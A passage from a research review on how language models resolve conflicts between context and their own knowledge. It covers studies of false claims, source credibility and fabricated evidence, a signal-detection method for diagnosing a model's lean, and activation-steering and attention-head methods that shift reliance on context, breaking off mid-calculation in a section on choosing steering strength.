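Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, measured total reliance on false claims in 16 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. For example, they asked a model whether London is the capital of France and, separately, whether Paris is, each time after stating that London is. A model counted as totally reliant on the claim only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris. The test used 3,462 false claims in 19 kinds of phrasing and excluded any fact that a model did not already know.

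Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less often than smaller ones. The post-trained Qwen3 models followed them at a high and fairly steady rate from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Llama models also followed context less often than similar-sized models from the other families, for unclear reasons.

In most pairs, the instruction-tuned model followed false statements less than or about as much as its base model did. The main exception was Qwen3 8B, whose instruction-tuned version agreed with them 18.1% more. This fits the table above, where post-training increased the influence of both users and documents on that model. The two studies are compatible because a model can become less responsive to context in general while shifting its remaining reliance from users to documents, as Llama 3 70B did.

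This test is one-sided, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean better discrimination. Du and colleagues speculate that larger models store more facts and so have stronger prior answers. To explain the effect of instruction tuning, they propose that it teaches models to attend more closely to instructions and examples in the prompt. This is less convincing, because it seems to predict more context-following, not less.

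*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the size trend. In the study, models rated their belief in false news claims from 1 to 5, with and without fabricated evidence. With the evidence, Qwen2.5-72B gave scores 4.8% higher than Qwen2.5-32B, and the paper concludes that scale can increase susceptibility. But the larger model also gave higher scores without the evidence. On the hardest claims, the evidence raised the smaller model's score more, from 1.90 to 3.69, compared with 2.56 to 3.85 for the larger model.

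### Reasoning before answering

Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, which Qwen calls thinking mode. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference comes from the reasoning. Li and colleagues found an average user-to-document ratio of 0.89 without thinking and 0.80 with it. When their figures are split by dataset, thinking lowered the average ratio from 0.88 to 0.58 on commonsense questions, a strong shift toward documents, but raised it from 0.89 to 1.01 on arithmetic. With thinking, the models solved 84% to 99% of the arithmetic problems unaided, so they had little need for either source.

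Reasoning can also make false evidence more persuasive. Wan and colleagues tested Qwen-turbo with reasoning on and off. On the hardest claims, its belief scores without evidence were almost equal (2.03 with reasoning, 2.09 without), but fabricated evidence raised them to 4.05 with reasoning and only 3.36 without. A plausible reading of both studies is that reasoning protects a model that can work out the answer itself, but otherwise may mostly elaborate on whatever the context supplies.

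### Strength of the prior answer

In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues found that models followed the document less often when they gave their prior answer a higher probability. The size of this effect varied across models and subjects, with the rate of following the document falling by between 1 and 4.5 points for each 10-point rise in that probability.

Weighing documents against the probability a model assigns to its prior answer would be sensible if these probabilities matched the model's accuracy, but often they did not. Llama-3 assigned its prior answers an average probability of 73%, but only 23% of them were right. GPT-4o assigned an average of 85% to its answers about names and got 45% right, while for sports records it assigned 50% and got 63% right. A model that weighs documents against these probabilities would tend to reject too many corrections about names and abandon too many correct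 answers about sports records. Models may thus differ in trust partly because they differ in overconfidence. But the evidence is only correlational, because Wu and colleagues did not manipulate confidence, and questions that are hard for a model may differ from easy ones in other ways.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separates two possible sources of a strong prior answer. Exposure is how often the fact appeared in the training text, and uniqueness is how consistently that text gave the same answer. Neither is directly observable, so the study used monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for exposure. For uniqueness, it used the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, treating more edits as a sign of lower uniqueness.

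The study asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. It then showed each model its own earlier answer, followed by a sentence asserting a false alternative. GPT-5.5 adopted the alternative for 94.6% of the subjects with the fewest page views and 71.0% of those with the most. The rate fell from 95.3% to 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash (96.0% to 94.5%). In a joint analysis, page views strongly predicted resistance, but edit counts did not (p = 0.89). The two measures were uncorrelated.

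The finding about uniqueness may not hold elsewhere. Facts about who directed a film do not change, so edits to an entry may reflect editors' habits more than real disagreement. The counts also cover a subject's whole entry, not just the fact in the question. Jeripity Venkata cites an earlier study of changing and disputed facts in which uniqueness was the better predictor. The result for exposure is better supported but may be confounded, because models are more often right about popular subjects and the main analysis did not control for whether the prior answer was right.

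### Who makes the claim, and how

A test that uses real facts mixes the effect of a source with that of the model's prior knowledge. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by inventing both the facts and the sources. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or event that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. They measured how much the models' answer probabilities changed when each table was attributed to an invented source, such as a newspaper with a made-up name. They ran every pair of tables in both orders to cancel any preference for position.

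Eleven of the 13 models preferred government and newspaper sources to named individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The models ranked sources similarly (Kendall's W, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.74), so source type probably explains differences between tests better than differences between models.

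Repetition could overturn this ranking. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice, the answer probabilities shifted by 30 points on average, and every model then preferred it to the government's version. Listing two social media users above a single copy of the table moved the probabilities by only about 6 points. So the models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it. In a RAG system, several pages that copy the same error could have a similar effect.

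Whether a model believes a claim also depends on how the claim is phrased. Across the models Du and colleagues tested, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority and even baby talk were unusually persuasive. Hedged claims, questions and reports of someone else's belief were unusually weak. Some of this is reasonable, since a hedge signals weaker evidence. But suppositions were also among the persuasive forms, although "suppose that London is the capital" asserts nothing. Models may have answered as if the supposition were true without believing it, and the test would have counted those answers as belief.

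#### The speaker's incentives

A careful listener also discounts claims from people who gain by making them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a Bayesian account of such discounting. It assumes that a speaker chooses words to maximise

λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. Praise from a speaker with a low λ and a large commission is therefore weak evidence of quality.

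The study combined four characters with four incentives to create 16 speakers, who recommended financial, property or medical options. Each model rated the speakers' trustworthiness, the value of their incentives and the quality of the recommended option. Wu, Liu and colleagues then compared the quality ratings with a Bayesian prediction based on the other two ratings. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 0.71 for the reasoning model o1, 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.29 for the small Gemma 3 4B. These correlations measure whether a model's judgements are consistent with one another, so a model could score well even if it misjudged who was trustworthy.

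The consistency nearly vanished on 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, where correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B ranged from about zero to 0.19. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. Long transcripts were part of the problem. In one condition that included the reminder, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero on the longest quarter. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but the gap suggests that a test with one-line claims can overstate how well a model weighs motives in practice.

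#### Evidence written to withstand checking

Three copies of GPT-4.1 fabricated the evidence in *The Facade of Truth*. One drafted support for a false claim, another flagged where the draft conflicted with well-known facts, and the third rewrote it to remove the conflicts. Wan and colleagues used this process to produce 4,800 claims with evidence, across eight subject areas and three levels of difficulty.

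The first drafts of the evidence did not raise GPT-5's belief in the hardest claims, which averaged 1.94 with no evidence and 1.72 with the drafts. Its belief rose to 3.57 after one round of rewriting and 3.91 after three. Across all the models, the rewritten evidence raised belief by an average of 93%. It also changed 29% of GPT-5's replies to people asking for advice, often from cautious recommendations to riskier ones. GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model, ended at 4.07 on the hardest claims, so years of progress had added little resistance.

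It is less clear how much of this shift was a mistake. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, and a reader with no way to check it might reasonably become more confident too. The experiment also had no matching set of true claims backed by genuine evidence.

### Diagnosing a particular model

A lean is only wrong relative to the conflicts that a model will face. Suppose that the context is right in a share p of the conflicts where either the context or the prior answer is right, and that all mistakes are equally bad. In the signal detection model from the previous section, the log of the evidence ratio at a threshold c is c × d′. The best threshold is the point where this equals the log of the odds against the context, so

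c* = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The best lean is zero when p is one half. When p is higher, the model should lean toward acceptance, and it should lean further if its discrimination is weaker.

In ClashEval, GPT-4o leaned about twice as far toward acceptance as Claude Opus, but the two leans would be best in nearly the same environment, with p at 69% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude Opus. The important difference between the models was in discrimination.

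Under the same signal detection model, with p at one half, GPT-4o's acceptance rates imply errors on 35.3% of conflicts. Moving its lean to zero would reduce this to 30.5%, the lowest rate possible without better discrimination (the normal probability below −d′/2). A uniform shift in trust could therefore remove only about 5 percentage points, and most of the errors come from weak discrimination. If the documents were right in 80% of conflicts, the optimal lean c* would be −1.36, and GPT-4o would be too skeptical instead of too credulous.

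Prompts can produce differences between models that look like stable traits. Jeripity Venkata gave the same models the same false sentences under several prompts. The figures below show how often each model adopted the false answer. The last column uses 100 of the 450 questions.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own earlier answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
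| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

DeepSeek V3 is the most resistant model in the middle column and the least resistant in the last. A tester who used only one of these prompts would draw the wrong conclusion about the model. The prompts also differ in more than one way, since the one for the middle column included a statement that a new source disagreed.

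Misread instructions can have a similar effect. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested whether ten open-weight models would confirm that a user holds a stated belief, true or not. The gap in accuracy between true and false beliefs ranged from +50 points for beliefs introduced with "I vaguely remember" to −14 points for those introduced with "I seriously doubt". Telling the models not to fact-check narrowed the gap, which suggests that they could do the task but had often misunderstood it.

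The following steps separate these possibilities.

1. Run the two-sided test with the prompt that the deployed system will use, and compute d′ and c. Estimate p from a hand-checked sample of real conflicts. If c is below c*, the model is too credulous for that setting, and if c is above c*, it is too skeptical.

2. Calculate the error rate that would remain at c*. If it is close to the present rate, the main problem is weak discrimination, and changing the lean will not help much.

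3. Compare right and wrong claims within bands of prior confidence. If d′ falls toward zero inside the bands, the model was mostly acting on doubt about its own answer, and was not detecting errors in the context. To compare two models, use questions on which both gave the same prior answer with similar confidence.

4. Test every model with every prompt. Include a neutral prompt, one that shows the model its earlier answer, and one that invites it to use its own judgement. In ClashEval, an invitation to use judgement reduced reliance on documents and made it fall faster as the prior answer became more probable. If the order of the models changes from prompt to prompt, report the results separately for each prompt.

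5. Repeat the test on a second dataset with a similar mix of subtle and absurd errors, because some models lean in opposite directions on different datasets. A logistic regression with terms for model, prompt, dataset and their interactions can show how much each contributes. A difference between models that survives across prompts and datasets is probably real.

6. Change the suspected cause and nothing else. Depending on the suspicion, switch thinking on or off, swap the source label, remove duplicate passages, or compare the base and post-trained versions. Asking the model which sources it finds credible is not a substitute. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour in 195 cases, and in 38 of them the two pointed in opposite directions.

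## Extracting a direction that shifts reliance on context

When a model relies too much or too little on context for its setting, a steering vector can shift that reliance. Extracting the vector requires access to the model's activations, so the method works on models with downloadable weights but not through an ordinary commercial API. Lou and colleagues (October 2026) use one of the simplest procedures and compare it with eight others on the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

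### A procedure in six steps

1. For each question, write a clean prompt that contains only the question, and a conflict prompt that puts a passage with a false answer in front of it. In one NQ-Swap item, the question is how many episodes the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has, and the altered passage says 775.

2. Keep an item only if the model answers the clean prompt and four rewordings of it correctly, and gives the passage's answer to the conflict prompt. This shows that the model knows the fact and that the passage changed its answer.

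3. At every layer, record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer begins. Average the activations over all the clean prompts and, separately, over all the conflict prompts.

4. Choose the layer where the two averages have the lowest cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Skip the final layer, where the activations may simply reflect the word the model is about to produce. This rule picked layer 10 in Llama, 16 in Gemma and Mistral, and 21 in Qwen3.

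5. At that layer, subtract the clean average from the conflict average. The result is the steering vector v.

6. To steer a new prompt, add αv at that layer to the last prompt token. Choose α on questions that played no part in the extraction, and report results on a third set. Lou and colleagues divided NQ-Swap 70/15/15 for this purpose.

Lou and colleagues subtract in the opposite order in step 5, so a strength of +1.6 in their main text is −1.6 here. (Their appendix tables on more complex tasks use positive strengths for more reliance on context, as here.)

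Setting α = −1 with this vector cancels the average shift that the passages caused at one layer and one token. Later layers can still attend to the passage's tokens, so this is not equivalent to deleting the passage.

The rule for choosing a layer takes little compute because it doesn't require test scores. To check it, Lou and colleagues steered at each layer in turn and found that control was generally strongest where the two averages differed most.

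### Results on NQ-Swap

The test used only questions that the model answered correctly without a passage. A program searched each reply for the original answer and the passage's answer, and credited the reply to one of them only if the other did not appear. The table gives the percentage of replies credited to each answer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
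| **Model's own answer** | | | | |
| Unsteered | 33.7 | 46.5 | 32.8 | 42.2 |
| Random-split control | 32.2 | 45.7 | 33.5 | 41.6 |
| Steered with negative α | 56.8 | 54.6 | 80.9 | 59.0 |
| **Passage's answer** | | | | |
| Unsteered | 49.4 | 36.7 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
| Random-split control | 49.2 | 37.1 | 51.9 | 45.3 |
| Steered with positive α | 55.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 | 60.2 |

Steering worked in both directions on every model, though the size of the effect varied widely. Negative steering made Gemma give its own answer 48 percentage points more often, but Qwen3 only 8 points more often.

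Every passage in NQ-Swap is false, so negative α reduced over-trust and positive α increased it. The results show that one vector can increase or decrease a model's reliance on context, but not whether it affects the model's ability to tell true passages from false ones.

The random-split control is weaker than it looks. Lou and colleagues do not define it, but the name suggests that they divided the activations at random and took the difference between the two groups' averages. Those averages would be nearly equal, so the difference would be much shorter than v and would barely affect the model at the same α, unless the researchers rescaled it. A random vector as long as v would be a stricter control.

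### Is the direction specific to conflict?

Unlike the clean prompt, the conflict prompt contains a passage, so v could reflect only the presence of a passage. To test this, Lou and colleagues built two more vectors the same way, one from passages that supported the right answer ("aligned") and one from passages about something else ("irrelevant"). They compared all three on four datasets. ParaConflict supports each false answer with an invented paragraph, MacNoise alters retrieved passages, and CounterFact states a false version of a simple fact. MemoTrap asks for a familiar phrase with an unfamiliar ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" ending with "heavy". The table gives the percentage of replies with the intended answer before steering, then the change in percentage points from each vector.

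| | Unsteered | Conflicting | Aligned | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toward the model's own answer** | | | | |
| ParaConflict | 15.9 | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| MemoTrap | 67.1 | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |
| CounterFact | 36.0 | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |
| **Toward the supplied answer** | | | | |
| ParaConflict | 81.7 | +14.8 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| MacNoise | 27.4 | +17.1 | +3.8 | +6.6 |
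| MemoTrap | 29.7 | +27.3 | +20.2 | +17.8 |
| CounterFact | 60.8 | +3.3 | −3.2 | −5.7 |

The vector from conflicting passages produced the largest gain in every row, and Lou and colleagues conclude that it captures more than general sensitivity to context. That seems right, but much of its effect does not depend on conflict. When the aim was to restore the model's own answer, the vector from irrelevant passages produced 48% to 82% of the gain. The control vectors usually did much less to make the model follow the supplied answer, and on CounterFact they did worse than no steering.

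The vectors also point in similar directions, which suggests that they share a large component. On NQ-Swap, the conflict vector had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the aligned vector and 0.88 with the irrelevant one. A cosine of 0.88 means that 77% of a vector's squared length lies along the other vector. So v probably consists mostly of a component that represents the presence of a passage, plus a smaller component that depends on the passage contradicting the model.

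### Other ways to build the contrast

#### Adding an instruction: ContextFocus

Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, wanted models to stay faithful to retrieved text. They also subtracted the activations for a bare question, but from those for a prompt containing a passage and an instruction to answer only from it. They used 1,501 NQ-Swap examples and worded the instruction 20 ways so that the vector would not depend on one phrasing.

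They chose the layer by steering at each one on 200 held-out questions and keeping the one that gave the most passage-based answers. They also add the vector to every token the model generates, while Lou and colleagues add it once, at the end of the prompt.

On NQ-Swap, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer 55.5% of the time. The full vector raised this to 75.4%. A vector from the passage alone reached 67.0%, and one from the instruction alone reached 64.0%. Anand and colleagues infer that the two signals work best together. However, the full vector is exactly the sum of the other two, since

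[h(instruction, passage, question) − h(passage, question)] + [h(passage, question) − h(question)] = h(instruction, passage, question) − h(question).

The sum may be longer than either vector, so at the same multiplier some of its advantage could come from its greater length rather than a better direction.

The method also worked on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, raising the rate of passage-based answers to single-step questions on another benchmark, ConFiQA, from 47.3% to 65.9%. In two of the paper's examples, steering with α = 2 made Llama 3.1 8B accept a statement that it rejected without steering. The first statement, that Brian Niccol runs Starbucks, was correct, and the unsteered model rejected it because its training data was out of date. The second, that John Williams composed the score for *Titanic*, was false.

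#### Changing only the instruction: the "knob"

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) compares two prompts that share a passage and question but differ in whether the instruction tells the model to ignore the context or use only the context. A difference in activations therefore cannot be explained by the presence of a passage or by its topic.

They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow these instructions. To find where the model represents the choice of source, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer, but the answer appeared only around layer 24. This suggests that the model selects a source before it retrieves the answer.

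At layer 16 they then trained a single direction, a vector u of length 1. They took a run with one instruction, replaced only its component along u with the component from the opposite run, and adjusted u until this swap flipped the answer as reliably as possible. To steer, they remove the instruction from the prompt and set the component to a fixed value c:

h ← h − (u·h)u + cu

Setting c = 6 steers the model to follow the context, and c = −6 steers it to use its own knowledge. Minder and colleagues count a question as correct only if the model gives the appropriate answer in both settings. With steering, the fine-tuned model was correct on 83% of questions, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same u gave 73% on the ordinary post-trained model, which had not been fine-tuned on the task. They also found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Steering toward the context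 worked better when the model could copy the answer than when it had to reason from the passage.

Setting a component to a fixed value erases differences between documents that adding to it would preserve. If one document leaves the component at 2 and another leaves it at −3, adding 4 gives 6 and 1, while setting it to 6 gives 6 for both. If the original gap partly reflected how credible each document was, the model would lose some of its ability to tell more credible documents from less credible ones. Minder and colleagues did not test for this, since their task always specifies which source the model should use.

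#### Selecting features: SpARE

Dense activation vectors mix many concepts, so moving along one direction can disturb unrelated behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to one recognisable concept. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes the simplest use, in which the dictionary direction of one feature becomes the steering vector.

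In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) combine many features in a method called SpARE. They give the model only conflict prompts, then sort the runs by whether it followed the passage or gave its own answer. They keep the features whose activity has the highest mutual information with that choice, and note which answer each feature is associated with.

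The edit depends on the prompt. Suppose the aim is to restore the model's own answer. If a passage-favouring feature averages 3 in the sorted runs but is 2 in the current prompt, SpARE subtracts only 2, to keep the feature from going below zero. If an own-answer feature averages 4 but is 1 in the current prompt, SpARE adds 3 to bring it up to its average. It then converts these changes into directions and adds them to h.

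On NQ-Swap, SpARE raised the rate at which Llama 3 8B gave its own answer from 26.6% to 47.5%, and the rate at which it gave the passage's answer from 42.7% to 77.7%. Adding a plain difference vector (ActAdd) raised these rates to 37.9% and 51.9%. The edit had to both remove and add features. The model gave neither answer when features were only removed, and it did worse than with no steering when they were only added. A fixed edit that ignored the current feature values had almost no effect.

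SpARE needs a trained SAE for the model it steers, and its way of choosing features may not be the best. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that SAE steering in general works better with the top-ranked features and similar ones than with the top-ranked features alone.

#### Editing attention heads: PH3 and JUICE

Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao et al., 2024) identifies "memory heads" that promote the model's own answer and "context heads" that promote the passage's answer. Its method, PH3, finds these heads by path patching. To score a context head, PH3 runs a prompt such as "The capital of France is Rome", then again with "Rome" replaced by an unknown token. In a third run, every head keeps its original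 output except one, whose output comes from the altered prompt. The resulting change in the prediction measures that head's importance. PH3 then sets the output of the unwanted heads to zero.

Across eight models from the GPT-2 to Llama 2 generations, removing heads raised either the average share of capital-city questions answered from the model's own memory, from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share answered from the passage, from 50.3% to 88.8%, depending on which heads were removed. Jin and colleagues warn that the removed heads may also have other functions, and they did not measure the damage to those functions.

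An attention head's effect can also reverse when the conflicting text changes. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ranked heads in Gemma 2B by their effect on one-sentence conflicts. When a coherent paragraph supported the false answer, two of the top four heads had the opposite effect. Combining useful edits could also weaken their effect. Editing three heads raised the probability of the right answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but editing ten raised it only to 0.14.

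Li, Chen and Tong explain this with a two-layer model in which the later head can both copy from the context and recall facts, depending on its input. If an edit removes the earlier head that triggers copying, the later head switches to recall. If the edit also removes the later head, the model loses the recall that the edit was meant to restore.

The JUICE method avoids the problem by running the model twice. The first run is unedited and records the outputs of a few selected heads. The second run adds scaled copies of those recordings, so an early edit cannot change what a later edit contains. Given coherent false paragraphs, unedited Gemma 2B gave the right answer 0.2% of the time on average. PH3 raised this to 42.4%, a single-run version of JUICE to 52.7%, and the full method to 73.4%.

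### How the methods compare

Lou and colleagues ran all of these methods on the same four models. Each cell below gives two rates on NQ-Swap. The first is how often the model gave its own answer when steered toward it, and the second is how often it gave the passage's answer when steered toward that.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 56.8 / 55.5 | 54.6 / 56.0 | 80.9 / 65.4 | 59.0 / 60.2 |
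| ContextFocus | 44.6 / 56.8 | 49.1 / 42.3 | 45.2 / 58.1 | 47.7 / 51.2 |
| Knob | 53.5 / 52.3 | 50.8 / 46.1 | 58.6 / 60.7 | 52.1 / 54.6 |
| SpARE | 58.7 / 52.7 | 49.2 / 54.4 | 77.3 / 68.3 | 55.4 / 55.9 |
| JUICE | 53.4 / 54.5 | 53.3 / 48.4 | 78.4 / 66.9 | 57.1 / 58.3 |
| PH3 | 48.3 / 52.4 | 47.8 / 51.5 | 61.5 / 54.3 | 49.5 / 49.1 |

The difference of means scored highest in five of the eight comparisons, 0.8 to 2.5 points above the next best method. SpARE did better at restoring Llama's own answers, and both SpARE and JUICE did better at making Gemma follow the passage. ContextFocus and CSKS, which uses small proxy models, did better at making Llama follow the passage. CSKS scored 57.2% on that comparison, although the paper's table marks 55.5% as the best result.

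These margins are small compared with the effect of seemingly minor implementation choices. When Lou and colleagues added their vector halfway through the chosen layer instead of at its end, Gemma's rate of own answers fell from 80.9% to 33.8%, while Mistral's rate of passage answers rose from 60.2% to 71.1%. Adding the vector at the last token of the prompt's answer cue, instead of the last token of the question, raised Llama's rate of own answers from 56.8% to 65.6%. A method's rank could therefore depend on how carefully the researchers tuned it. The results support starting with the difference of means because it is simple and competitive, but they do not show that it is generally the most effective.

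### What the vector represents

#### Reading a concept and changing it

A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the activations, may not give the best steering vector. Its weights, one for each activation, form a direction that detects the concept, but another direction may be better at changing it.

A linear classifier's weights can differ from the pattern of change in a model's activations. In an invented example, one activation is higher by 2 on average when the model follows the context than when it doesn't, and another is higher by 1. Within each group, the first has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.25. If the two vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, giving weights of 0.5 and 4. It weights the second activation eight times as heavily as the first, although the first changes more when the behaviour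 changes. The difference of means is (2, 1), the average change in each activation.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions between these two:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes the variation within each group and I is the identity matrix. Increasing λ shifts the result from a direction suited to classification toward the difference of means. For a fair comparison, the strength of each direction was adjusted so that all of them had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text.

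Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that the best steering direction was closer than the best probe to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. An intermediate direction sometimes beat the difference of means, by 27% to 56% for sentiment, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for extraction matched those used for steering. They did not test reliance on context, but their results are still a reason to steer with a difference of means and not to treat an accurate probe as evidence that its direction will steer well.

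#### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a Bayesian account of what steering does. They treat a model's behaviour as reflecting its belief in a hidden concept, such as "I am playing this character". Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior probability. In log-odds, the two effects add:

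log-odds of the concept = prior log-odds + shift from steering + evidence from the prompt

Because the sum is in log-odds, the same shift changes the probability by different amounts on different prompts. A shift of 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 5% only to 13%. Behaviour may therefore barely change over a range of steering strengths and then flip quickly. The log-odds model predicted held-out behaviour closely in five tests of adopted personas, with an average correlation of 0.98.

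If reliance on context works the same way, with "the context is right" as the concept, steering would add the same amount to the log-odds for a sound document and a false one. This would change lean but not discrimination. Bigelow and colleagues did not study knowledge conflicts, but data from Lou and colleagues allow a rough check. As they strengthened the false context in stages, Llama's rate of giving its own answer fell from 33.7% to 17.1% without steering and from 56.8% to 47.9% with it. In log-odds, the effect of steering grew from 0.95 to 1.49 instead of staying constant. Averaging over many questions can distort this calculation, so the result does not refute the account, but it suggests treating strict additivity as an approximation.

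### How extraction goes wrong

If the paired prompts differ in length or topic, the vector will include those differences. Lou and colleagues' conflict prompts are longer than their clean prompts, which may explain much of the similarity between their conflict and control vectors. One remedy is to use the same questions and subtract the average for aligned passages from the average for conflicting passages of similar length. In SpARE, both groups contain passages, but the questions on which a model follows the passage may differ in topic or difficulty from those on which it doesn't. Comparing the two groups within each topic would reduce this problem. However, close matching may also remove components that help to steer. Anand and colleagues also built a vector from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that were identical except for the final letter, A or B. It raised the rate of passage answers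 to 69.5%, compared with 75.4% for the vector from their looser contrast.

Selecting only clear-cut items narrows what the vector can capture. Step 2 keeps facts that the model knows well and passages that overrode them, so every item is a case of over-trust. The extraction never includes a correct passage that fixes a wrong answer. Lou and colleagues found that negative steering raised the rate at which the model gave its own answer on hard questions from 12.4% to 49.8%, but the model knew the answers to those questions too. A vector for correcting under-trust needs its own check on questions that the model gets wrong unaided. Extracting a second vector from those questions and measuring its cosine similarity with the first would also be useful.

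With too few examples, chance differences between prompts can dominate the average. The number needed depends on the size of the contrast. Anand and colleagues found that a vector from 1,500 examples had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with one from 13,500. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as it usually does, even 20 pairs would give a cosine of about 0.99 for their contrast. A subtler contrast, such as aligned against conflicting passages, would need more examples because the difference is smaller relative to the noise. Selecting heads can be more sensitive to the number of examples. With coherent false paragraphs, PH3's average score on Gemma 2B fell from 42.4% to 0.1% when Li, Chen and Tong selected heads using 4 examples instead of 200. A simple check for a steering vector is to extract it separately from two random halves of the data and compare the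 results.

Steering too strongly degrades the text. In a sweep by Anand and colleagues, the passage's answer appeared in 36.1% of replies at α = 0, 70.8% at α = 2 and only 24.3% at α = 4, where over half of the replies contained obvious repetition. The share of replies containing the original answer fell throughout, from 30.4% to 7.5% to 5.0%, so a tester who tracked only that figure would have thought the strongest setting was best.

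Scores that leave out broken replies can hide the same problem. On MacNoise, Lou and colleagues report that a strength of −1.6 raised the rate at which Llama gave its own answer from 46.7% to 72.4%, while valid replies fell from 1,047 to 749. If the rates are shares of valid replies, as they appear to be, Llama gave its own answer about 542 times, up from about 489, which is a rise from 47% to only 52% of the original 1,047. At −2.0, only 159 valid replies remained. Steering can also do harm when there is no passage. On MacNoise questions that Llama had answered perfectly without a passage, steering it toward its own knowledge cut accuracy from 100% to 80.8%. Each sweep should therefore include prompts without a passage and count empty, repetitive and off-topic replies in the total.

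## Choosing the sign and strength of steering for a given model

A model needs a negative α if it accepts too many wrong documents and a positive α if it rejects too many right ones. It is hard to tell which problem a model has, because the answer can change with the test.

The table below compares the unsteered results that Lou and colleagues report for NQ-Swap and MacNoise. Each cell gives the percentage of replies with the model's own answer, then the percentage with the passage's answer. The remaining replies contained both answers or neither.

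| | NQ-Swap | MacNoise |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 33.7 / 49.4 | 46.1 / 27.3 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 46.5 / 36.7 | 50.8 / 22.2 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 32.8 / 52.6 | 45.5 / 25.4 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 42.2 / 45.8 | 50.3 / 23.8 |

On NQ-Swap, Llama, Gemma and (narrowly) Mistral gave the passage's answer more often than their own, while Qwen3 did the opposite. On MacNoise, all four gave their own answers more often, by 19 to 29 points. The models' ranking by how often they followed the passage also changed between datasets. Qwen3 followed it less often than Gemma on NQ-Swap but more often on ParaConflict, which uses invented paragraphs (95.8% of the time against 70.4%).

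These shares also do not show which lean is an error. Both tests measure only over-trust, so a developer who relied on them alone would choose a negative α for every model, including Qwen3. To choose the sign, the developer also needs to know how often the model accepts correct documents and how often the documents will be correct in actual use.

### Setting the sign by expected loss

Let p be the share of conflicts in which the document is right, counting only conflicts where either the document or the prior answer is right. As before, H and F are the rates at which the model accepts right and wrong documents. If rejecting a right document costs C₁ and accepting a wrong one costs C₂, the average loss per conflict is

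L = p × C₁ × (1 − H) + (1 − p) × C₂ × F

The first term is the cost of under-trust and the second is the cost of over-trust.

Wu and colleagues measured H = 0.901 and F = 0.313 for Claude Opus in ClashEval. As a worked example, suppose that steering with a negative α would lower these rates to 0.80 and 0.15 (invented figures) and that both costs are 1.

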